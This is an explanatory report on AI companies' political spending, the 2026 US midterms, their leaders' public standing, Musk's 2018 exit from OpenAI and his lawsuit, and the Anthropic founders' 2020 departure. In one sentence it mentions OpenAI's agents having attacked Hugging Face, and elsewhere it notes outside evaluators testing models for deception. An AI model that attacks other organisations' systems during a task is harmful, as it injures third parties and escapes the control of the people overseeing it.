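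The network has a Democratic arm called Think Big, a Republican arm called American Mission, and a nonprofit called Build American AI. By April it claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). FEC records show a total of about $80.8 million for the super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Unpaid pledges and undisclosed gifts to the nonprofit could explain much of the difference.

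Public First began a few months later as a rival network that supports stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run it. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to the nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action, but barred the use of either gift to influence an election. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network's lead super PAC, and other Anthropic employees gave it more than $2 million, according to Transformer's *Public First* (2026). One Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000.

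Meta funds election committees directly with company money. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project to fight state AI bills that it considers too burdensome, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Its three other committees include one in California and two that back candidates of different parties. The committees work mostly on state legislatures, where SB 53 and the RAISE Act originated. Google has no comparable network, though it and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to the Brennan Center.

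| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without them | Defeating state AI bills that Meta considers burdensome |
| Company money | $100,000 from Perplexity and $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz | $40 million from Anthropic, which may not go to elections | $45 million from Meta to one committee |
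| Executives' and investors' own money | $25 million from the Brockmans and $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz | $1 million from Amodei and over $2 million from other Anthropic staff | None known |
| Advertising for or against candidates for Congress | $37.3 million | About $26.4 million | Little, since the focus is on the states |

The advertising figures come from FEC records and leave out state races, running costs and general campaigning on AI. Public First says it put more than $63 million into the midterms in total.

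### The November 2026 midterms

The two networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in June for a New York seat in the House. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. According to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), Public First's Democratic arm spent $15.03 million supporting him, more than half of what the network spent on candidates for Congress.

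Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Leading the Future could still present the result as a warning to other legislators. The race also drew attention to the group. Its only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said in October that he would not give again.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed in the November elections had won, with two races still undecided. Public First won 10 of 17. These figures reflect which races the groups entered more than how persuasive they were. A group that backs 40 certain winners and loses all eight of its difficult races still has a success rate of 83%. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested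 general-election races.

The side backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Most of the losing money came from crypto. Leading the Future made its largest general-election investment in Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, spending $5.2 million to support her over the year. She lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline", according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026).

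Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election night, and in an exit poll two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won control of Congress, but many other things were going against the Republicans that year, so AI alone doesn't explain the result. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, far more than the two AI networks combined. Around half of it went to Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race.

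Public First got the result it wanted in some races. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat after the network gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican whom Public First had opposed.

Some of the winning candidates that Leading the Future supported disagreed with it. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI.

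Still, the network may not need a friendly majority. Jesse Hunt, its spokesman, pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants to stop a bill has to persuade only 41 senators to block it or the president to veto it. The network's money may matter more in negotiations over a bill than it did on election day.

### Did OpenAI's leaders fund the other side?

Critics accuse OpenAI's leaders of asking for regulation in public while paying to defeat the people who would pass it. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In October, Leading the Future was supporting congressional candidates such as Andy Barr, who wants to block state AI laws, and Julia Letlow, who opposes "heavy-handed" regulation. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that the industry's leaders were giving "lip service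 to regulation".

OpenAI replies that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, that the company has never funded Leading the Future, and that it neither directs the network nor sees how it operates. In June it wrote that no outside political group speaks for it. Hunt also denies that any part of the network has received OpenAI money. He says the network's two leaders, Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, make all the decisions. The FEC filing supports the denial of OpenAI funding, but only for the super PAC. It lists OpenAI as Brockman's employer, but every individual donor has to state an employer.

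Even so, OpenAI had ties to the network. Lehane advised on setting it up, and people who work on AI policy believe he picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither side denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote in a text message in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI says that Lehane is no longer involved and that neither the company nor the Brockmans have given to Leamer's group.

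Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, in which case his message doesn't show that the company paid. It would still show that someone inside the network saw little difference between OpenAI and its president, and candidates probably saw it the same way.

The network's positions have also followed OpenAI's. In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. After OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in 2026, Build American AI did the same, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act. These endorsements could be a sign of OpenAI's influence, or the network may have noticed that voters wanted regulation. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315 only after it had passed, when opposing it would have achieved nothing.

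Hunt says Leading the Future wants "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". Brockman wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI doesn't mean being against regulation. Both views are compatible with preferring a single federal law to many state ones. That preference doesn't easily explain the spending against Bores, because OpenAI now names his law as a possible model for the federal one, and Leading the Future endorsed it while trying to keep him out of Congress.

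The charge therefore fits Brockman better than it fits Altman or OpenAI. The Brockmans donated $50 million this election cycle, mainly to help Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Half went to Leading the Future and half to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, who rejects AI guardrails. Two months after signing Trump's accord, Brockman also signed a proposal for limits far stricter than any those groups support.

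He made the gift to Leading the Future in September 2025, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so he may have changed his mind. He also cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. But in the message announcing this, which The New York Times obtained, he said the super PAC had become a distraction for people at the company, not that it was wrong about regulation. Altman's comment in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working was also about its results.

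### Does Anthropic ask for rules that suit it?

Anthropic's political spending mostly matches its public statements. It says states should be free to regulate AI until there is an adequate federal law, and it funds a group that takes the same position. WYSU (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced its first gift, it said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups opposing regulation. No one has found Anthropic's leaders paying to defeat legislators who wrote laws they say they support.

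That consistency doesn't rebut critics who say the rules themselves would benefit Anthropic. The company was already publishing a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little that it wasn't doing. Stricter rules could also help it sell Claude as the careful choice. Anthropic was much less supportive of SB 1047, which would have exposed it to lawsuits, and its draft federal bill of October 2026 would have overridden state laws. On this record, Anthropic has supported mild rules more readily than expensive ones. Amodei's November proposals would cost the company more, but its lobbyists have not yet spent a year pushing for them.

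The Pentagon dispute is the best counterexample, because Anthropic could have kept the contract by giving in. But the dispute was over the company's own terms of sale, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to restrain itself than of the laws it wants for others.

Public First, which campaigns for transparency in AI, is also less open about its own donors than one might expect. Its nonprofit had passed about $24 million to the network's three super PACs by the end of September. If Anthropic's $40 million can't go to elections, the $24 million must have come from other donors, whom the nonprofit doesn't have to identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* made this complaint when the sum was much smaller.

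The restriction on Anthropic's gifts also has less effect than it appears. Suppose a group has $20 million from donors who set no conditions and needs half of it for research and public information. If Anthropic pays for the research and information, the group can spend the whole $20 million on elections without breaking any promise. Anthropic's money bought no advertisements for Bores, but its gifts may have freed other donors' money to pay for them.

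## How visible the leaders are, and what publicity does to their power

A company can influence the rules through political spending, and its head can also make the case publicly to legislators, employees and investors. Publicity can also strengthen a leader's position inside the company, but it gives the leader's opponents material to use.

### Where the leaders speak

Amodei relies on long essays, published months apart. They let him set out a whole argument without interruption, but they also leave a detailed record of his views. A passage from 2024 was still causing him trouble two years later in the quarrel over handover.

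Altman posts on X and gives long interviews. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, his second appearance on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*, he discussed hiring, energy, how to revive St. Louis, and whether AI could change people's minds by accident. Interviews give him less control than essays give Amodei, because the interviewer can raise a subject he would have avoided.

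Musk has the most direct channel to the public, since his company owns X. Altman and Hassabis post there, so they partly depend on a competitor's platform. Zuckerberg controls Facebook and Instagram. Axios' *Zuckerberg deeply unpopular among U.S. adults in new survey* (2025) reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had significantly changed their platforms to align them more closely with Trump's movement.

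Zuckerberg explains his views in open letters, memos to staff and podcasts. His comments to staff often reach the press, as his remark about the slow progress of Meta's agents did. Governments would probably listen to Hassabis even if he never posted anything, because he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The leaders sometimes appear together. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had the executives on stage join hands and raise them. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side, raised separate fists instead. On 23 September they both briefed the UN Security Council. Governments may take a warning more seriously when it comes from competitors who dislike each other.

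### What the polls measure

From 21 to 23 April 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 US adults about several technology executives. It published the results for three of them in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026). In an August poll for the broadcaster CNBC, the research company Generation Lab asked 18- to 34-year-olds whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. The last column gives the Generation Lab results as TechSpot reported them.

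| Leader | Not familiar (all adults) | Favourable | Unfavourable | Trusted on AI (ages 18–34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2% | 34% | 47% | 30% |
| Sam Altman | 31% | 18% | 28% | 31% |
| Dario Amodei | 50% | 12% | 13% | 24% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | No figure | No figure | No figure | 29% |
| Demis Hassabis | No figure | No figure | No figure | Not asked |

Nearly everybody had heard of Musk, but half of American adults had not heard of Amodei. Among people with an opinion of each man, about 48% viewed Amodei favourably, 42% Musk and 39% Altman. Amodei's figure is based on only about 500 people.

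Amodei's low score in the Generation Lab poll may therefore reflect how few people know him. The shares who trusted and distrusted each leader add up to about 100%, which suggests that respondents couldn't say they had never heard of someone. A young person who didn't recognise Amodei's name would reasonably have answered that they didn't trust him. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) presented the result as a striking verdict on the industry, a stronger conclusion than the question supports.

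Reports of the poll also disagree about how many respondents distrusted Altman. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* puts the share at about 75%, TechSpot's figure implies 69%, and The News International gives roughly 70%. Neither Gizmodo nor TechSpot gives the sample size, so the small gaps between Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg may not reflect real differences.

Comparing leaders across polls is also risky. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) found in mid-June that 42% viewed Musk favourably and 48% unfavourably. His favourable score was eight points higher than in Verasight's April poll, but Verasight had offered a neutral answer, which 16% of its respondents chose, and Napolitan polled only registered voters. Napolitan's earlier polls are a better guide to the trend, and they show Musk's favourable score falling from 47% in June 2025.

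Pollsters differ even on how many US adults have heard of Sam Altman. YouGov's *Sam Altman fame & popularity tracker*, which surveys between 1,125 and 1,547 US adults each quarter, puts the share at 46%, while Verasight's figures imply 69%.

Zuckerberg is widely known and disliked. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, posted a January poll of about 1,800 people in which 34% viewed him favourably and 49% unfavourably. A year earlier, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* surveyed 5,086 adults and found that majorities in both parties viewed him unfavourably. Neither poll is comparable with Verasight's. Generation Lab asked about Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, instead of Hassabis.

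No public dataset appears to compare how often the press covers these five leaders or how often each has testified to a legislature. A simple count of testimony would be misleading anyway, because Zuckerberg's has mostly been about social media.

A company can have a good reputation even if many people don't know who runs it. Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the Axios Harris Poll, according to Axios (2026), a month after half of Verasight's respondents said they didn't know Amodei. In the Axios Harris Poll, Republicans rated OpenAI one point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Most people interviewed in May for Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) didn't know enough about the AI companies to tell them apart, though several praised Anthropic's position on military and surveillance uses.

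The leaders' warnings have reached the public without making people trust the leaders. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Slowing down would be good according to 55% and bad according to 13%, The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A later Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

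### A famous head is expensive to remove

Investors, customers and staff come to identify a well-known chief executive with the company. If the board dismisses one, it has to convince all of them that the company will be as good without him. Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for a share offering that could value it at $1 trillion. At that valuation, if investors thought OpenAI was worth 5% less without Altman, dismissing him would cost its owners $50 billion.

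A famous leader can also respond to the board in public. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 but did not explain their reasons convincingly, and they reinstated him within a week after much of the staff threatened to leave.

The general public had little to do with that. Even in April 2026, nearly a third of American adults said they didn't know who Altman was. He needed support mainly from OpenAI's employees and investors, so a poll of all adults is a poor measure of how hard he is to dismiss.

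Fame protects a leader less securely than voting shares do. Musk's voting shares let him keep control of SpaceX even if he becomes deeply unpopular. Altman has no such voting control, and if his reputation fell far enough, investors might press the board to replace him.

### Public promises give others something to check

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, which let staff, journalists and legislators ask OpenAI whether the evaluators had arrived and what they could see.

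OpenAI announced on 16 November, 65 days later, that it was bringing in outside researchers to evaluate its models' safety. According to TheWrap, they included teams from METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. This looks like progress on the pledge, but outside researchers can evaluate a model without an employee's access to the company. California's attorney general also sued OpenAI that day, so the pledge may not have been the only pressure on the company.

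A promise from a company's head helps employees because they can ask the company to keep it, which is safer than accusing him of being wrong. It doesn't protect employees who break other rules. For example, OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October after they published an open letter.

Altman also told Fortune in September that leading companies were discussing collective action. This is much harder to hold him to because he named no date, limit or measure, so he could truthfully say for years that the discussions were continuing. Umoh argued at the time that a warning must eventually lead a company to act differently because of the risk.

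The law sometimes holds leaders to what they say. In August 2018 Musk posted on Twitter (now X) that he had secured funding to take his car company, Tesla, off the stock market. The US securities regulator sued him for misleading investors. To settle, he had to step down as chairman of Tesla's board for at least three years, and he and the company each paid $20 million. SpaceX and Anthropic now have public shareholders too, so their heads have to be similarly careful. But a regulator could more easily prove a lie about funding than a broken promise to take "as long as necessary" over safety.

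### When a leader's credibility becomes the company's problem

On 6 April 2026, The New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It runs to more than 16,000 words, much of it about Altman's removal and return in 2023. Farrow said they worked on it for a year and a half and interviewed more than 100 people. They also read unpublished internal memos and obtained over 200 pages of documents relating to a close colleague, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

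People close to Altman had privately questioned whether he was fit to lead such a powerful company. OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, compiled memos that Farrow and Marantz described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever and Amodei now run competing companies, which gives them a reason to damage Altman. They compiled the memos before they had those companies, so the memos are better evidence than anything the two might say now, though they are still collections of complaints from people who had fallen out with him.

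Altman sat for numerous interviews with Farrow and Marantz, and Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) gave him credit for doing so. The interviews let him give his side, but they also gave the reporters more to examine. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz later defended their comparison of Altman with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, by saying that Altman makes the comparison himself.

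Later that week, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home at 3:45 a.m. That afternoon he responded to the attack and the New Yorker article in a blog post, and published a family photograph in the hope of discouraging another attack, as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported. He called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". The timing doesn't show that the article prompted the attack. In the same post he said he was averse to conflict and not proud of it, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*.

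OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric, according to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026). Calmer language might make executives safer, but if the risks are as large as several of them believe, playing those risks down would leave the public less informed.

Altman's credibility became a financial risk for OpenAI during Musk's lawsuit against the company that spring, which threatened its leadership and up to about $150 billion of its money. Musk's lawyer told jurors that OpenAI could not win if they didn't believe Altman, and former colleagues questioned his honesty when they testified. The jury rejected the case because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict removed the threat without settling whether Altman was honest.

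The trial lawyer James Rubinowitz told Reuters that every large investor would still read the transcript and judge Altman's credibility before buying shares, The Standard reported. The analyst Dan Ives called the verdict a "huge win" despite the damage to Altman's image. OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, citing safety, so neither prediction has been tested.

It is also unclear whether the investigation changed public opinion. Verasight's survey began 15 days after the investigation appeared, but no matching survey exists from before. In August, Altman was still the second most trusted of the nine leaders in the Generation Lab poll. Such an investigation may affect a company mostly through investors, courts and employees, who have more reason than most people to read a 16,000-word piece about its chief executive.

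### Leaders who say little

Larry Page and Sergey Brin's votes at Alphabet give them more formal power over Google's AI than Hassabis has, but Page almost never speaks in public. In September 2018 a Senate committee left an empty chair for Google after the company declined to send Page or Pichai to a hearing on foreign interference in US elections. Senators criticised Page's absence, but they had no testimony from him to quote later.

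Silence has the same advantage in the argument over pacing. Critics can compare what Amodei wrote in 2023 with what Anthropic did in 2026. But if Page never made a promise about AI safety, critics can't accuse him of breaking one, and a worried Google employee can't appeal to one. Google's four releases in the autumn drew attention to its speed, but they didn't contradict any pledge by its controlling shareholders to slow down.

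Leaders who talk constantly may not commit to much. Musk replied briefly in support of pacing but promised nothing about xAI. He comments on AI so often, and changes his mind so openly, that his staff can infer little about what he will do from one more statement. Altman's pledge on evaluators was also brief, but he named something OpenAI would have to do.

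## The founders' splits at OpenAI: Musk in 2018, the Anthropic group in 2020

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after failing to get control of a planned for-profit company. Dario Amodei and his six Anthropic co-founders left in December 2020. The two sides of each split are now competitors, so documents from the time deserve more weight than later recollections. More of these documents are available from Musk's departure than from Amodei's, because Musk sued.

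### The 2017 talks

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly to keep Google from being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding commitments and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. He gave $38 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's own count of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

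By the summer of 2017 OpenAI needed far more computing power. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly, and he wanted to expand from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. In July Musk told Greg Brockman that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might not be any longer, according to a note Brockman wrote afterward. The note appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released during the lawsuit and by OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) reports that in September Musk registered a public benefit corporation to become the new OpenAI.

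The founders then disagreed about who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own 50% to 60% of the shares. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would have the right to appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Sam Altman would hold three seats. The board would later grow to 12 or even 16 members, and on a board of 16 his four seats would carry 25% of the votes.

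This promise to give up control was weaker than it looked. Musk's four of the seven seats would have been a majority, and under his terms all but one of the existing directors had to approve a new one, so any two could block an addition. If his appointees followed his wishes, he could have kept the board at seven indefinitely. He wrote that sensible boards almost never fight over a single vote, and he may have meant it, but the others would have had to trust him.

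Brockman and Sutskever objected on 20 September in an email titled "Honest Thoughts", telling Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. The founders all worried that Demis Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and Brockman and Sutskever thought it was a bad idea to build a company that would let Musk create one.

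They had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and noted that his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motive and how it fitted with his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from challenging Musk's terms sooner.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He privately told Musk's liaison Shivon Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever.

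### How Musk left

Musk then asked for two more board seats and wanted Brockman and Sutskever to promise to stay for a time and not to recruit colleagues if they left. They were still considering these requests on 6 November, when Brockman wrote the diary notes that became central to the lawsuit. "The true answer is that we want him out," he wrote. He predicted that if they later set up a for-profit without Musk, Musk could correctly say they hadn't been honest with him. He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without him.

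Musk's lawyers quoted some of these lines, and OpenAI answered with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). It argued that Brockman was explaining why he and Sutskever should refuse Musk's terms, since accepting them and then starting a for-profit would have been a lie. The longer extracts support that reading and show that Sutskever thought it would be wrong to force Musk out. But Brockman is still uneasy in them about what they might do next, and OpenAI acknowledges that its founders privately considered taking Musk off the board.

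OpenAI also claims that during the talks Musk said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and spoke of his children controlling AGI. It published no notes from the time to support either claim, so they are weaker evidence than the emails.

Musk was also tired of funding OpenAI. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained in November that he had supplied 70% of the cash, when he had expected to be one donor among many. OpenAI considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. The idea worried members of its safety team, and by the end of January 2018 Musk opposed it too. He wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

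Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla so that Tesla's revenue could pay for research. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that this was OpenAI's only hope of matching Google. They refused, and he left the board that month.

Musk raised little objection when OpenAI planned a for-profit subsidiary. In December 2018 he told its leaders that they had no chance of being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change, and that they needed billions of dollars a year. In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft announcement of the subsidiary, which the nonprofit would control. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. In October 2022, after seeing OpenAI valued at $20 billion, he called it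 "a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had offered him shares and he had turned them down.

Nobody in these emails proposed building AI more slowly. Musk was afraid of losing to DeepMind and wanted to go faster. Brockman and Sutskever's safety concern was about who would control AGI, and they wanted to address it by limiting one person's power. A shortage of money forced the founders to redesign the organisation, and they split because they could not agree on who would control it. Musk's later complaint that the others betrayed a nonprofit is hard to reconcile with his own demand for most of the shares. But he did not invent the grievance to hurt a competitor, because in September 2017, more than five years before he founded xAI, he was already objecting to funding someone else's start-up.

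### What the court decided

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He alleged that they had breached a charitable trust by turning a charity he funded to other purposes, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves from it. He also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor. OpenAI replied that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, and that developing advanced AI had required far more money than donors would give.

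Musk asked the court to remove both men and undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. He also sought damages, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him. The Los Angeles Times puts the sum at more than $100 billion, and The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* puts it at $150 billion.

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

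Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022. Each claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the harm before its date. Musk said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. That was difficult to argue because Altman had emailed him the plan for the for-profit subsidiary more than five years before he sued.

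International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* explains that because Musk's claims were late, the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Musk said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, while OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Neither statement follows from the verdict, since someone can sue too late over a real wrong, and a competitor can have a valid complaint.

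Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. That court did receive an appeal in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring its staff. A San Francisco judge dismissed that suit in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

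### The "Countries" plan

As Musk withdrew, OpenAI had to find other funding, and one idea for raising it turned Amodei against the company's leaders. Most of what is known about this and his later departure comes from two articles. Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book and obtained internal emails and chat logs, wrote one for The Atlantic, which 凤凰网's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) summarises. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for the other, a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished.

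The idea, known inside OpenAI as "Countries", began as an international alliance that would develop AGI together and share its benefits. Five people told Roose that it became a plan in which countries including the United States, China and Russia would contribute money to compete for priority in using AGI. According to Hagey and Jin, the idea grew out of a presentation by a policy adviser Amodei had hired, who suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies, and eventually governments, to coordinate. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money. When Amodei asked which governments would be the buyers, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them.

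That answer has some logic, because a country that expected only its enemy to have AGI might attack before the AGI was ready. But Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered resigning. In an internal email he warned that the plan could intensify competition between countries and that OpenAI might lose control of how they used AGI. He also asked how OpenAI could claim to serve all of humanity while selling access.

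OpenAI denies that it ever considered selling AGI to any country and says it discussed only international cooperation. In a July 2017 email to Musk, Brockman listed a "government project" as the last stage of OpenAI's path, but he named no country and did not mention selling access, so the email is consistent with either account. OpenAI shelved the plan after Microsoft became an investor. Amodei's email is the best evidence that his quarrel with OpenAI began over policy, because he wrote it years before he had his own company to promote.

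### Promises, releases and credit

Amodei's distrust of Altman also dates from around Musk's exit. In 2017 Musk had asked for a list of what each employee had contributed, and OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its staff of 60, which horrified Amodei. In early 2018 he agreed to stay after Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei later learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if he did badly. Both promises could technically be true, but the second gave the two men considerable power over Altman.

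Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI had promised in its charter that if another careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Amodei wanted the contract to say that Microsoft could not prevent this. He says Altman agreed to arrange it, failed to, and let him believe the matter was settled. Altman told Roose that he didn't remember the dispute.

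The following year OpenAI prepared to let outside customers use GPT-3, its new language model. Amodei, worried about misuse, asked Altman who had access. Amodei saw an approved list of customers, then discovered a longer one, and suspected that managers had bypassed the safety review. Altman also wanted to give the rapper Kanye West early access. The company dropped the idea after Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work and later co-founded Anthropic, objected.

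The Anthropic group's disagreements with OpenAI were about who could use a model, under what checks, and whether it could trust Altman's word. Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and was not trying to stop OpenAI from building larger models. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that his group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because it disliked selling products.

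Much of the fighting was about credit and who worked on which project, and had little to do with safety. Amodei, then research director, refused to let Brockman work on the language models. Amodei's sister Daniela, who was helping to lead the project, offered to step down rather than have Brockman on it. Amodei resented Brockman for discussing the charter on a podcast, because Amodei thought he had contributed more to it, and was angry when Altman and Brockman left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. In November 2019 Altman emailed the board that Amodei would become vice president of research and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei agreed not to disparage other people's projects.

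The truce lasted a few months. Altman then accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, saying another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who said she knew nothing about it. Altman denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him, according to Hagey and Jin.

Other people made similar complaints about Altman, which matters because competitors might embellish a story like this. Brockman and Sutskever had written in 2017 that they couldn't fully trust his judgement. In a statement that Musk's lawyer put to Altman at the trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, described him as saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She had clashed with Daniela Amodei over safety, so she had no obvious wish to help the Amodeis, but by the time of the trial she had founded her own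 AI company.

### Seven people leave

In 2019 Amodei wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary because commercial pressure could override it. He considered moving to DeepMind, until his colleague Jared Kaplan asked why he didn't start his own company. By 2020 the group had a secret chat channel called "BATNA", a negotiators' term for the best option if talks fail.

Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. According to 凤凰网, he also wanted the safety team, under his leadership, to have the power to stop product releases. OpenAI refused.

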